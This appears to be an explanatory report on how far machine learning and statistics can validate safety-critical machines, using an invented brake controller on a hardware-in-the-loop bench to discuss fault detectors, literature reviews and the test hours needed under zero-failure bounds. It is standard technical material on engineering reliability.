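# Limits of data-driven methods for validating safety-critical engineering systems

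## What does it mean to validate a safety-critical machine with data?

Data-driven validation uses statistics or machine learning to judge whether an engineered system is fit for service. Engineers apply it to brakes, engines, flight controls and other safety-critical machines, often because a modern test campaign produces more recordings than people can review. Some of its limits come from the algorithms, and others from problems with testing that predate them.

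### Safety, verification and validation

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) lists anti-lock brakes, electronic stability control, reactor controls, ventilators and train protection as examples. Safety engineers define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe once its risk is below a level that society tolerates. Many industries also grade systems by a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights could need level 1, while fly-by-wire flight controls would need level 4, with more redundancy, stricter design rules and more rigorous testing. Validating a brake therefore means showing that dangerous failures are rare enough, not that they are impossible,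 and this is partly a statistical task.

The evidence comes from verification and validation, which NASA's systems engineering handbook treats as separate activities. Verification checks a product against its written "shall" requirements. Validation checks whether the product does its intended job in its intended environment, to the satisfaction of the people who need it. Suppose the specification of a brake controller covers dry and wet asphalt but omits loose gravel. A controller that meets the specification may still stop a car badly on a gravel farm track, and verification would not reveal the problem. The handbook allows validation under simulated conditions, and on models as well as finished products. Much of what follows depends on that allowance, since a test bench is a simulation.

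The V-model sets these activities in order. *Data-Driven Methods and AI in Engineering Design* (Afifi, Wittig et al., 2025), a review of the engineering literature, traces the model to Barry Boehm's 1979 work on software and reduces it to system design, implementation, integration and validation. Engineers work down the left side of the V, breaking the requirements for the whole machine into requirements for subsystems and then for single parts. At the bottom they build the parts and write the code. They then work up the right side, joining the pieces and testing each assembly against the document at the same level on the left. They test a circuit board against its specification, the complete brake against the system requirements and, at the top, the car against what drivers need. If everyone overlooks a hazard when setting the first requirements, it may not surface until the final tests,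 after the team has built everything else. Errors found late cost far more to repair, so methods that allow realistic tests earlier are appealing.

### What counts as data-driven, and what it replaces

The term "data-driven" has no standard definition. Afifi and colleagues adopt one that covers methods that derive insights or control actions directly from data, without a traditional engineering model, which rests on physical knowledge, assumptions and analytical formulas. This definition is broad enough to include both a failure rate estimated from test hours and a deep neural network.

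Faults in a truck's air brakes can be detected with a physical model or with a classifier trained on data. An air brake pushes a rod to press the lining against the drum, and as the lining wears, the rod has to travel further, until the brake loses force. A mechanic can measure this stroke by hand. A model-based detector calculates it from the pressure in the brake chamber and the equations of the mechanism. Raveendran, Devika and Subramanian (2020), in *Brake Fault Identification and Fault-Tolerant Directional Stability Control of Heavy Road Vehicles*, found that earlier detectors of this kind covered only some conditions, such as low and medium braking, and needed extra pressure sensors. They trained a classifier on wheel speeds, which the anti-lock system already measures. The classifier learned from training examples to link patterns in the four wheel speeds to the state of one brake,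 without using any equation for the brake.

On a test bench, the limit is usually how much of the recorded data people can read. Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026), in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, note that one run of a driver-assistance or powertrain function may record hundreds of signals, one to ten thousand times a second, for several hours, and that a campaign can include thousands of runs. Scripts with hand-set thresholds can process this volume. For example, one requirement in their work is that when the pedal or throttle signal becomes implausible, the engine may run more than 10 per cent faster than demanded for at most half a second. A script can check this on every recording, but it reports only that the engine crossed the limit, not which fault caused this or where the fault occurred. It also misses any kind of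 failure for which nobody wrote a threshold.

In one arrangement, a script first checks the recordings against the requirements, and a learned model diagnoses only the recordings that violate one. A wrong diagnosis then sends an engineer to the wrong part. Other teams use the model to search the recordings for faults, so a wrong answer can let a faulty machine pass validation.

### Two roles for a learned model

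A learned model used to test a machine from outside is a validation model, while one that helps run the machine is a learned component. The same algorithm can serve as either. Raveendran's classifier is meant to run on board: when it flags a weak brake, a controller corrects the steering or shifts braking force between the wheels. If it were run on a bench with test recordings, it would be a validation model. An error in the component may make one truck swerve within seconds, whereas a defect missed by the validation model has no effect for months, by which time it is in every vehicle of the series.

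Standards bodies draw a similar line. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) treats AI inside a safety function separately from AI that helps engineers design and develop one. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its scope, as given by BSI, the British standards body, extends the second category to "design, develop and verify". ISO/IEC also grade an AI system's influence in use, on a scale summarised in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026). The scale runs from A1, where the AI makes automatic decisions within the safety system, to D, where it has no effect on the safety function. The hydrogen predictor falls under D because it informs the operators while a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it.

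Researchers have paid more attention to fault detectors for vehicles in operation than to those for vehicles in development. Abboush, Ghannoum and Rausch (2026), in *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach*, attribute the gap to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, whose requirements extend to development methods and tools. Besides fault detection, the earlier work surveyed in *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation* (2026) includes a language-model agent that generates test cases and automates bench tests. What follows is mainly about models used for validation, but it also covers learned components where attempts to validate them meet the same limit.

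### How a test bench works

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing connects a real control unit to a real-time simulation of the rest of the machine. *Enhancing Safety-Critical Brake System Testing with Vector SIL over Complex Vector HIL* (Májer, Fodor, Panyi and colleagues, 2024) describes an HIL test bench for a brake-by-wire system, in which a sensor reads the pedal, software computes the right pressure and an electric motor produces it. The bench includes the control unit, with its own processor and software, and real coils of the kind that move the hydraulic valves, but no car, road or brake fluid.

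In each cycle of the loop, the simulator computes how fast each wheel would be turning and sends matching sensor signals to the control unit, along with the messages that the engine, gearbox and airbag controllers would send in a real car. The control unit responds by driving current through the valve coils. The bench measures that current, a hydraulic model converts it into brake pressure, the simulated car slows down, and the new wheel speeds go back to the control unit. All of this has to keep pace with the real hardware.

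Engineers can simulate the control unit as well, so that a test runs on an ordinary PC. Májer and colleagues ran the same anti-lock braking test both ways. The curves nearly coincided, peaking at about 98 units in software and 100 on the bench, but the software curve was smoother because no real electronics added noise. The missing noise hardly matters for checking the control logic. A fault detector, however, has to work through noise, so data from the cleaner simulation would be less useful for training it.

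A bench also lets engineers cause faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. *Real-Time HIL Testing and Validation for Multi-ECU Smart Brake Systems* (Sathiyamoorthy, 2025) describes a bench for brakes with a separate controller at each wheel, where the team could simulate sensor failures, emergency manoeuvres and changes of road surface without a vehicle. In *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis*, Abboush, Knieke and Rausch (2026) inject faults into the signals between the control unit and the simulator, choosing the type, location and timing of each fault. A sensor value can freeze, drift, arrive late or vanish. When they froze the engine-speed signal, the engine immediately rose from 750 to 2,300 revolutions per minute. Losing data packets from the accelerator pedal had no visible effect at first, but from 75 seconds onwards the car jerked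 severely. Delayed effects like this are the reason to read the whole recording and not only the moment after the injection.

### Training data, test data and two kinds of error

Because the engineers know which fault they injected and when, they can label every stretch of a recording. In supervised learning, an algorithm uses labelled examples to adjust a model until its outputs match the labels. The engineers fit the model on a training set and measure its performance on a test set that they have held back. Abboush and colleagues use 80 per cent of their data for training and 10 per cent for testing. The remaining 10 per cent is for tuning the model during development. Machine-learning researchers call this validation data, but it is unrelated to validating a machine, and the shared word regularly causes confusion between them and engineers.

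A fault detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a healthy recording, or miss a fault by passing a faulty one. Most detectors produce a score, and engineers choose the score above which a recording counts as faulty. If they lower this threshold, they catch more faults but also get more false alarms. On a test bench, a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time, while a missed fault may end up on the road, so the two kinds of error should be reported separately. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, combines them. If 990 of 1,000 recordings come from healthy brakes, a detector that passes every recording is 99 per cent accurate but misses all ten faults.

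A validation result also depends on what the test set contains. In the language-model study, the two best of four models named the right fault in 31 of 38 recordings. All 38 contained a fault, so the result measures how well the models tell faults apart but not how often they raise false alarms. Raveendran and colleagues included sound brakes. They trained on 1,296 bench runs and tested on 499, in three classes: no fault, a 10 per cent loss of braking torque and a 20 per cent loss. They stopped at 20 per cent because their analysis showed the truck leaving its lane at 30. Their best classifier was right in 92 per cent of the test runs. Their confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted ones, shows how often the model mistook a weak brake for a sound one.

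### The brake controller

This report uses one invented example throughout, based on a bench similar to these real ones. A manufacturer tests a passenger car's electronic brake controller on a HIL bench. The engineers describe its operating conditions by ten factors: vehicle load, initial speed, road grip, slope, steering angle, pedal force, tyre wear, brake temperature, outside temperature and battery voltage. Each factor takes one of four values. Road grip, for instance, can match dry asphalt, wet asphalt, snow or ice. For every run, the engineers pick one value per factor, inject a fault or leave the system healthy, and record wheel speeds, brake pressures and valve currents. A fault detector trained on earlier runs then processes the recordings, and they open only those it flags.

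Dangerous failures of a well-designed brake are so rare that even a long series of clean runs leaves their true frequency uncertain. Their rarity also means that the detector has few real failures to learn from and must be trained mostly on faults that somebody thought to inject. High accuracy on recordings from this bench may not carry over to another car or another kind of defect. Drivers will meet combinations of road, load and weather that no run contained. Each new factor multiplies the number of possible combinations, so there is soon too little time to test them all. When the detector passes a recording, the engineers cannot easily find out whether it relied on the state of the brake or on an incidental feature of the bench. Computing time is also limited, because the simulator must keep up with the real controller, and any detector later installed in the car must produce a result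 while the driver is still braking.

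## Which limits do reviews of the engineering literature report?

Engineers who work on real products report most of the difficulties described for the brake bench. The widest survey of these reports is a systematic review by Afifi and colleagues, published in November 2025. In a systematic review, the reviewers set their search terms and selection rules beforehand and state how many papers remain after each step, so that others can repeat the search.

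### A review of 114 studies

Afifi and colleagues searched Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore for English-language papers from January 2014 to 1 July 2024. The search required both a term such as "machine learning" or "statistical" and one such as "product development" or "mechatronic system", and it returned 1,689 records. They removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and kept 114. They assigned 52 to system design, 30 to implementation, 26 to integration and 20 to validation, placing ten papers under two stages.

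Validation is thus the least studied stage, and its methods are also the most conservative. Classical statistics is still the dominant approach, whereas design and implementation rely mostly on machine learning. Of the 16 validation papers listed in the review's appendix, six use only statistics, seven combine statistics with machine learning, and three use only machine learning. Typical statistical tasks are fitting a curve to the lifetimes of parts or comparing a driving simulator with measurements from a real car. The review attributes the preference for statistics to transparency, because an engineer can state the assumptions behind a fitted lifetime curve and check them against the data.

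The search terms probably make validation papers look scarcer than they are. The search string for validation added only the words "validation" and "verification", while "test" and "fault" appeared only in the string for integration. As a result, several studies of bearing faults count as integration, and one on fault detection in complex systems counts as design. A paper on a fault detector for test recordings could have ended up in any of these groups or in none. Design has such a large lead that it would still rank first with different search terms, but the gap between integration (26 papers) and validation (20) may come from the wording of the search.

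The review covers mechanical and mechatronic products of every kind, and it classes only three of the validation papers as safety validation. One sets verification objectives for Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events by probabilities. Another selects test scenarios for a predictive cruise control, and the third maps assurance techniques for autonomous systems. The other papers concern performance, reliability or everyday operation, so most of the limits in the review come from work in which a missed failure would not necessarily hurt anyone.

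### Five kinds of limit

Afifi and colleagues sort the limits they found in the validation papers into five categories. One paper can mention several, so the counts add up to 31.

| Limit | Typical complaint | Papers | Share of validation papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data availability and quality | Failures are rare, field data have gaps, and tests cover too few conditions | 9 | 45–60% |
| Domain specificity | A method suits one kind of product and transfers poorly to others | 6 | 30–40% |
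| Computation | Thorough checking competes with real-time operation, especially on embedded processors | 6 | 30–40% |
| Scalability | The number of tests grows exponentially as systems become more complex | 5 | 25–33% |
| Interpretability | People cannot follow how a model reaches its output | 5 | 25–33% |

The shares are ranges because the review gives inconsistent totals. Its overview assigns 20 papers to validation, but its detailed section analyses 15 and its appendix lists 16. Only 16 fits the overall total of 114, because 52, 30, 26 and 16 add up to 124 and ten papers appear twice. Some of the detailed figures also exceed 15, with six studies of virtual systems, seven of physical systems and six that mix the two, making 19. Some counts may therefore come from an earlier, larger selection. Data problems are the most common limit whichever total is right, but the other four categories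 differ by at most one paper, which is too little to rank them.

The counts also show only how many papers mention a limit (nine for scarce data, five for interpretability), not how serious it is. They depend heavily on the methods used in the papers. Six of the 16 papers use only statistics, and someone who fits a lifetime curve has no reason to report that a model is opaque. If all five mentions of interpretability come from the ten papers that use some machine learning, half of those papers raise the problem. That share would be more relevant to a team that trains a neural network to read test recordings.

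The findings for the integration stage offer some support, as they come from a mostly separate set of papers. Afifi and colleagues also found too few records of rare failures there, along with models that did not generalise to new operating conditions and heavy demands on computing. Yet 22 of the 26 integration papers were case studies, which typically demonstrate a new method on one representative problem, and only four used field data or operational tests. Case studies seldom test a method until it fails, so these papers probably mention fewer limits than their methods have.

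### What the cited papers studied

The review names only six papers as examples of particular limits. It cites one, a framework for testing networks of satellites, as an example of exponential growth in the number of tests. The other five vary widely in how relevant they are to safety-critical machines.

The claim that failures are rare comes from *A Comprehensive “Real-World Constraints”-Aware Requirements Engineering Related Assessment* (Kyamakya, Tavakkoli and colleagues, 2022), which sets out what a monitor for sick or elderly people in bed should be able to do and reviews methods for building one. In its main example, sensors under the legs of the bed record movement and weight, and a statistical model learns the sleeper's usual pattern and reacts to exceptions. The rare events are therefore unusual behaviour by a person. Kyamakya and colleagues stress that a human in bed differs in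 many ways from the machines that most research on anomalies covers.

Part of the problem also applies to engineering, since a bed monitor and a brake-fault detector both receive mostly normal data and few examples of what they should detect. But the monitor can keep learning about its user while in service, whereas a validation model has to assess a new controller before any customer has driven the car. The paper is not evidence of how rare failures are in engineering or how much their rarity harms a detector.

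The paper by Kyamakya and colleagues is more useful on computing, although the review does not cite it for that. They conclude that only a combination of graph networks and deep learning could meet all their requirements. For immediate market needs, however, they point to adapted statistical methods, which cost little and can run entirely on the device. Practical constraints, including the hardware, therefore favour a method they consider less capable.

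The review cites work on electric cars when discussing low data diversity and poor test coverage. In *Training and Validation Methodology for Range Estimation Algorithms* (2019), Petersen, Thorgeirsson and colleagues propose a way to validate a learned component that predicts how much energy a trip will use. They had 21 recorded drives by different drivers, 2,088 km in all. They tested how well the predictor adapts to one driver by cutting a drive into three segments, training on two and testing on the third. They tested how it copes with a change of driver by holding back one whole drive and training on the others.

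The errors varied more in the single-driver test. The paper gives the small amount of training data as the suspected cause, an average of 66 km against about 2,000 km in the other test. With so few drives, the study could not separate the effect of the driver from that of the amount of data. The paper also states that a convincing evaluation takes thousands of kilometres on the road, and that developers who rely on test drives must record new data for every software version.

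This is good evidence that there can be too little test data even when the quantity of interest is easy to measure. Every trip yields a prediction error, so 21 drives give at least 21 results. A dangerous brake failure might not occur even once in 21,000 drives, so 21 drives would provide almost no information about it. A poor range estimate is also more likely to strand a driver than to injure one.

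The remaining three papers also concern cars. According to Afifi and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2023) estimated accelerations at points on a car body that are hard to measure, so that durability tests would need fewer sensors. The review cites their paper for two limits, dependence on training data and resource requirements. Their filter is noncausal, meaning that it estimates each moment from measurements taken both before and after it. It therefore works on finished recordings and could not run live in a moving car, so the paper has little bearing on real-time limits.

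Son and colleagues (2020) modelled the vibration of a steering column and used a surrogate model to save computing time. In their review, Afifi and colleagues cite this one case study as an example of domain specificity, simplification and high costs. Sohier and colleagues (2021) worked on specifying simulations for an autonomous car so that engineers could validate and reuse them more easily. The review cites their work as an example of simplification and of a process that is only partly automated.

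The review gives no examples of two of the limits that matter most here. It counts five papers that discuss the black-box problem and six that raise computational constraints, particularly in embedded systems, but it does not identify which papers report an opaque model or a processor that was too slow. The review is therefore useful for finding which limits engineers complain about, but it is weak evidence of how much those limits matter.

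### The same limits in learned components

There is more research on learned components than on validation models, and two large surveys cover it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews work from January 2015 to September 2020, with an emphasis on transport. The survey narrowed 13,464 search results to 217 papers. Selection took considerable judgement, and at one stage two readers disagreed about 300 of 1,463 papers. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. At the time, no standard for certifying machine learning existed, and the ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI, published in 2024, was still in preparation.

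The National Academies report presents the consensus of an expert committee rather than a count of papers. It describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and covers learned components in physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids.

Both surveys, like Afifi and colleagues, report that data are a central problem. Tambon and colleagues found that researchers tested their methods mostly on standard image collections, such as handwritten digits and small pictures of animals and vehicles. Only about a fifth of the datasets came from driving or aviation. The National Academies committee found few public datasets for safety-critical applications. A method can therefore have many published tests without having been tested on a safety-critical system such as a brake.

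The National Academies report also explains why more data of the usual kind may not help. Learning algorithms normally minimise the average error over the training set, so they tend to lose accuracy on rare cases when this improves accuracy on common ones. Suppose 2 per cent of the brake recordings come from braking on ice. If training lowers the error rate on the other 98 per cent by one percentage point, the error rate on ice can rise by almost 49 points and the average will still improve. Adding recordings in the same proportions would not change this trade-off.

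The committee proposes dividing the operating domain into scenarios and setting a required accuracy for each, so that good braking results on dry asphalt could not offset poor ones on ice. A separate team would specify and collect the test data. This approach addresses rare conditions that somebody has anticipated. For unforeseen conditions, the committee concedes that any estimate assumes that the novelties in the test data resemble those the system will meet later, which nobody can check before deployment.

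All three sources also report that models transfer poorly. The National Academies report describes a racing drone whose controller had learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the course, human pilots easily outperformed it. Tambon and colleagues looked at detectors meant to warn when an input is unlike the training data. Researchers usually tested these detectors by training them on one image collection and checking whether they rejected another. Passing this test does not show that a detector would notice every unfamiliar input in service. Similarly, a fault detector on a test bench could give a confident answer about a kind of defect absent from its training data.

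The two surveys give reasons for the limits of interpretability that are missing from the engineering review. Tambon and colleagues point out that researchers often have no known correct explanation to compare with the one a method produces. The National Academies committee compares explanation methods to debuggers, the tools programmers use to find errors. The methods can reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature, but they take a lot of human labour, which is already scarce on a test bench.

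The best image classifier cited in the National Academies report is right 97 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. Taken at face value, the classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher than that baseline. The comparison is loose, because the classifier's errors are counted per image while safety targets usually apply per hour of operation, and many misread images do no harm. Still, the committee concludes that existing learning methods cannot close the gap on their own, and that engineers must build safeguards around the machine-learning component, such as radar that still works when a camera fails. The threshold scripts already in use on test benches could provide a similar safeguard for a validation model.

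### What the three surveys leave out

Tambon and colleagues excluded papers that use machine learning to improve software testing, which ruled out much of the work on validation models. They also excluded hardware. The National Academies report deals with models that are part of the machine itself, and none of its ten research gaps concerns onboard computing time. Of the three sources, only Afifi and colleagues report the limit on real-time computation, and they do not identify the papers it is based on.

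Findings about learned components apply only partly to validation models. Scarce data and poor transfer affect both, because the algorithms are the same. Deliberate attacks, such as stickers that make a vision system misread a stop sign, are a serious concern on the road but much less of one on a test bench, where the manufacturer controls the inputs. The engineering review covers validation models but includes work only up to July 2024, so it omits the recent work on using language models to diagnose faults in test recordings.

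None of the three surveys reports how often a validation model passes a faulty machine. Tambon and colleagues come closest. In 2021 they called for guarantees on how often a learned component makes an unsafe prediction on unfamiliar input without raising an alarm, and wrote that nobody had yet developed such guarantees.

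## How much testing without a failure would show that a system is safe?

Engineers have long put an upper limit on a whole machine's failure rate by running it, counting its failures and calculating the highest rate that would plausibly fit the count. A well-designed brake will usually get through its tests without a dangerous failure. That result still gives an upper limit, but halving the limit takes twice as many hours of testing without a failure.

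### The zero-failure bound

If dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours, a 1,000-hour test has a 37 per cent chance of ending without a failure, and a 3,000-hour test has a 5 per cent chance. A higher rate would make that chance smaller. After 3,000 hours without a failure, statisticians would therefore put the rate below one per 1,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence.

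For a failure-free test of length T, solving e^(−rT) = 0.05 gives rT = 3.0, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/T at 95 per cent confidence. At 99 per cent confidence it is 4.6/T. The same numbers apply to systems that act only on demand, such as emergency shutdown systems. After n successful demands, the probability of failure per demand is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

An illustrative target for the brake controller is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To show that the controller meets this target, the manufacturer would need 300 million hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 34,000 years on one test bench running continuously, or 340 years on a hundred benches. A million cars driven for 300 hours each could accumulate those hours in a year, but a million customers would already be relying on the brake by then.

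The test is also hard to pass. A brake that only just met the target would have a 5 per cent chance of running for 300 million hours without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the target. If one failure did occur, the limit would rise to about 4.7/T, and the engineers would need about 474 million hours in total, with no second failure.

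IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, sets a maximum failure rate for each safety integrity level. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the failure-free hours needed to show that a continuously running function meets each level. The last column of the table converts the hours needed for 95 per cent confidence into years of running one unit.

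| Level | Failure rate below | Hours at 95% confidence | Hours at 99% confidence | Years on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

The brake target corresponds to level 4. Testing to level 1 is feasible, since 100 units could complete the hours in about four months. Functions that act on demand also need much less testing. For these, level 4 allows one failure in 10,000 demands, and showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes 46,000 successful demands. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that engineers ran a test of this size on the reactor protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, but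 only after licensing.

The standard applies these rates to complete safety functions. For the software inside them, it recommends development methods and does not require a measured failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that the failure-rate requirement still applies to the software. They know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated to an assessor that software met it.

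### Extrapolating from bugs already fixed

Requirements for aircraft are stricter still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. Ten units running at once would take an average of about 114,000 years to produce the first failure, and few developers can afford to test more than ten units of such expensive equipment. To demonstrate the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, the ten units would have to run without a failure for three times as long.

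Developers find bugs during testing, fix them and watch failures become rarer. A reliability growth model extrapolates this trend, so that the earlier test hours also contribute to the estimate. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first fix and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second would need that chance to be about 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the developers would reach this level after removing 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

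Littlewood explains that progress slows down because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood also shows the slowdown in the debugging records of a command and control system. Reaching an average of 289 seconds between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 seconds took 70 times that long.

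His more basic objection to growth models for safety-critical software is that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the trend before the fix contains no information about that fault. A cautious assessor would treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours since the repair.

### Conditions for using the bound

Littlewood's rule also applies to software updates. If the million cars receive an update every three months, each version runs for 75 million hours. If no failure occurs in that time, the record supports an upper limit of four failures in 100 million hours, which is four times the target. Hours on earlier versions count only if the engineers can show that the update made nothing worse. This is especially hard for a learned component, because retraining can change its outputs for inputs it used to handle correctly.

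Retraining a validation model leaves the brake unchanged, so the hours still count, but the engineers should run the new model over the stored recordings in case the old one missed a failure. Ladkin lists perfect detection of failures among the conditions for using the bound, and on the brake bench this depends on the fault detector. If the detector misses one failure in five at random, the engineers need 375 million hours instead of 300 million. If it always misses a particular kind of failure, hours without a detected failure provide no evidence about that kind.

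The mix of inputs during testing must also match the mix in later use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match must be exact. Their example is software with a maintenance mode. A technician enters this mode with a special combination of inputs, and the software then stops performing its normal function. The supplier's operating records will rarely include this mode. If the same combination occasionally arises in a new application, the software will keep failing there despite its clean record.

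Ladkin also describes a developer who assured safety assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Its record up to then had depended on GPS signals being available, a condition that nobody had written down.

Even when the mix of test conditions perfectly matches real use, rare conditions are poorly tested. If 2 per cent of driving takes place on ice, 300 million hours without a failure include only 6 million on ice. The upper limit on the failure rate for braking on ice is then one failure in 2 million hours, 50 times higher than the overall limit.

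Finally, the chance of failure must not depend on what the program did earlier. A protection function that restarts from the same state after each demand can meet this condition. The formula is much harder to apply to an operating system that runs for long periods, because each run from start-up to shutdown contains a practically unique sequence of inputs. Ladkin considers a client with logs of 100 million failure-free hours on such a system, more than three times the amount needed for level 3, and concludes that using them to establish its reliability is close to infeasible.

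### Faster tests and backup systems

Some systems can process inputs much faster in testing than in service. If a program receives one input a day and a computer needs a tenth of a second to test each, the computer covers more than 2,000 years of operation in a day. Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected wait for a failure in their aircraft example would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. With one input a minute, the wait would still be 1,900 years.

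They add that this seldom helps with real-time systems. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, and checking each answer often takes longer than producing it. Brake controllers are also fast, and a test on an HIL bench can run no faster than the real control unit. A pure simulation can run faster, but its results depend on how closely it matches the real brake.

Another approach is to combine several programs whose individual reliability can be confirmed by testing. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the versions vote on every output, and each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test for independence at such low failure rates. Researchers have tested for it at higher failure rates, and it did not hold. In the best-known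 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood attributes this partly to programmers making similar mistakes and partly to some inputs being difficult for everyone. Two fault detectors trained on the same recordings would probably miss some of the same faults for similar reasons.

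Littlewood sees more promise in pairing a complex main system with a very simple backup. Sizewell B pairs a main system containing 100,000 lines of software with a hard-wired backup. Engineers may be able to prove that a simple enough backup contains no faults. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup is imperfect. If these two uncertainties are independent, the chance that both systems fail on a demand is at most one in a million. Testing can support the figure for the main system, but the 1 per cent is a judgement about how good the proof is.

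### Using prior evidence

Bayesian inference includes such judgements, which the zero-failure bound ignores. It starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and shifts it towards the rates that best fit the test results. The method gains little when there is no real prior knowledge. Littlewood cites a result he published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993, that a system that has run for t hours without a failure has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t hours. This follows if every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, because the chance of surviving a further s hours is then t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the brake would have a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another 10,000.

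Stronger prior evidence could come from earlier models of the brake, design reviews or proofs about the code. But engineers rarely know enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can add unjustified confidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the prior beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends this method and applies it to driverless cars, because showing that they are safe through failure-free testing alone may take infeasibly long.

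A simple version shows how much the prior matters. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the brake controller has no dangerous fault at all. The worst case for the remaining probability is a failure rate just above the target r, since higher rates would show up sooner. After T clean hours, the engineers can be confident that the rate is no higher than the target with a probability of at least

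p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−rT)).

If they can justify a p of 90 per cent, they reach 95 per cent after about 75 million hours, a quarter of the original requirement. With a p of 50 per cent they need 294 million hours, almost the full original requirement. With only 100,000 hours of bench time, they must start with a p of 94.995 per cent to reach 95. A bench test of that length without a failure would therefore barely raise their confidence, although a failure would still be very informative.

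A high prior is also hard to justify. Littlewood notes that there is little data on how reliable software from a given development process turns out to be, and that such data would describe only an average. For the Sizewell B software, the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. After extensive testing and analysis of the code, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only a limit of one in 1,000. When the safety of the whole plant was reassessed, this turned out to be enough.

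Later work extends the conservative method to systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes studies in which operation before an update supports claims about the new version, provided there are grounds to assume that the update was an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a manufacturer releases vehicles in stages and uses each stage's safe operation to justify the next. This limits the early risk but still relies on prior evidence. A manufacturer could not safely double its total hours on the basis of the zero-failure bound alone, because T hours without a failure are compatible with an average of three failures in the next T hours.

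### Software small enough to test

For some small programs, the necessary tests take only hours. Ashmore (2014) argues this in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, drawing on work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. About 4.6 million tests without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a million. When his team tested a control algorithm already in use, each processor core ran 320 tests a second. At that speed, one core would finish the 4.6 million tests in about four hours.

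A program that takes only three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs. Ashmore calculates that 32 cores could try them all within a day. Exhaustive testing removes the need for a statistical bound, but it still requires a correct specification and an automatic way to check each answer. In his system, this checking took up most of the computing time.

Ashmore wants even rough figures because engineers use them to decide which part of a system to improve. If they enter an unrealistically low failure rate for the software, they will direct their effort to mechanical parts that may matter less. He accepts that continuous real-time software is a harder case, because the 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours of testing. His approach could suit a brake controller routine that converts pedal position into requested pressure, provided the routine has no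 memory of earlier inputs. It would not suit the complete anti-lock function, which responds to how the wheel speeds change over time.

### What driverless cars have shown since 2016

Driverless cars are the largest public test of these calculations. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a failure to match, with 95 per cent confidence, the human record of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the 3/T rule applied to miles. Paddock said in Fortune (2016) that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years, and that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before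 release.

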